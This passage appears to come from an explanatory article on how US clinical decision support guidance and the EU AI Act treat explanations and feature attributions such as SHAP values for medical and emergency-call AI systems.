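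One example comes close to a request for attributions. In it, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The software fails Criterion 4 partly because it gives the clinician too little information about the inputs and training data, and none about the "key variables" that influenced its recommendations. A list of SHAP values would be an obvious way to identify those variables.

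The examples that pass use other kinds of information. Software for kidney failure shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a treatment guideline. Software for chronic lung disease compares the patient's daily steps with those of similar patients and reports how many days of data are missing. The guidance therefore doesn't require feature attributions, even for software that seeks the exemption. It says developers may need usability tests to show they meet Criterion 4, but such tests can only establish whether clinicians understand the information, so an unfaithful list could pass if it were clearly laid out.

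### What EU law asks

Under the European Commission's ethics guidelines, explainability is useful but not essential, provided that developers of unexplained systems take other steps to be transparent. The binding EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Annex III classes systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending help or triage emergency patients. The cardiac arrest model fits this description well, and the stroke model probably does too, although it works on a line for less urgent complaints.

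Three articles of the Act concern explanations:

| Article | Who receives the information | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system | The means to understand its limits, stay aware of over-reliance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it |
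| 86 | A person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision |

None of these articles requires feature attributions. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which allows for systems that have no such ability. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to consider when available. A developer could try to comply with both articles by providing a well-calibrated probability, error rates for different groups of callers, and instructions on what to ask after an alert. Regulators and courts may eventually expect more, since much of the wording is open to interpretation.

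Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation, but it covers the decision more than the model. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a helpline nurse relies on the absence of a stroke alert and tells a patient to see a general practitioner the next day. If the article applies, the service would have to explain what part the software played and why she gave that advice. It could do so by saying that the software raised no alert, that it misses a known share of strokes, and that the patient's symptoms seemed mild. A list of words might add detail, but the service would need to know that the list was faithful before giving it to a patient as the reason.

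The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Clinical software can belong to both groups, because much of it is also a medical device. Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, so a patient whose scan was read by a network would not have the same right unless Annex III also listed that use.
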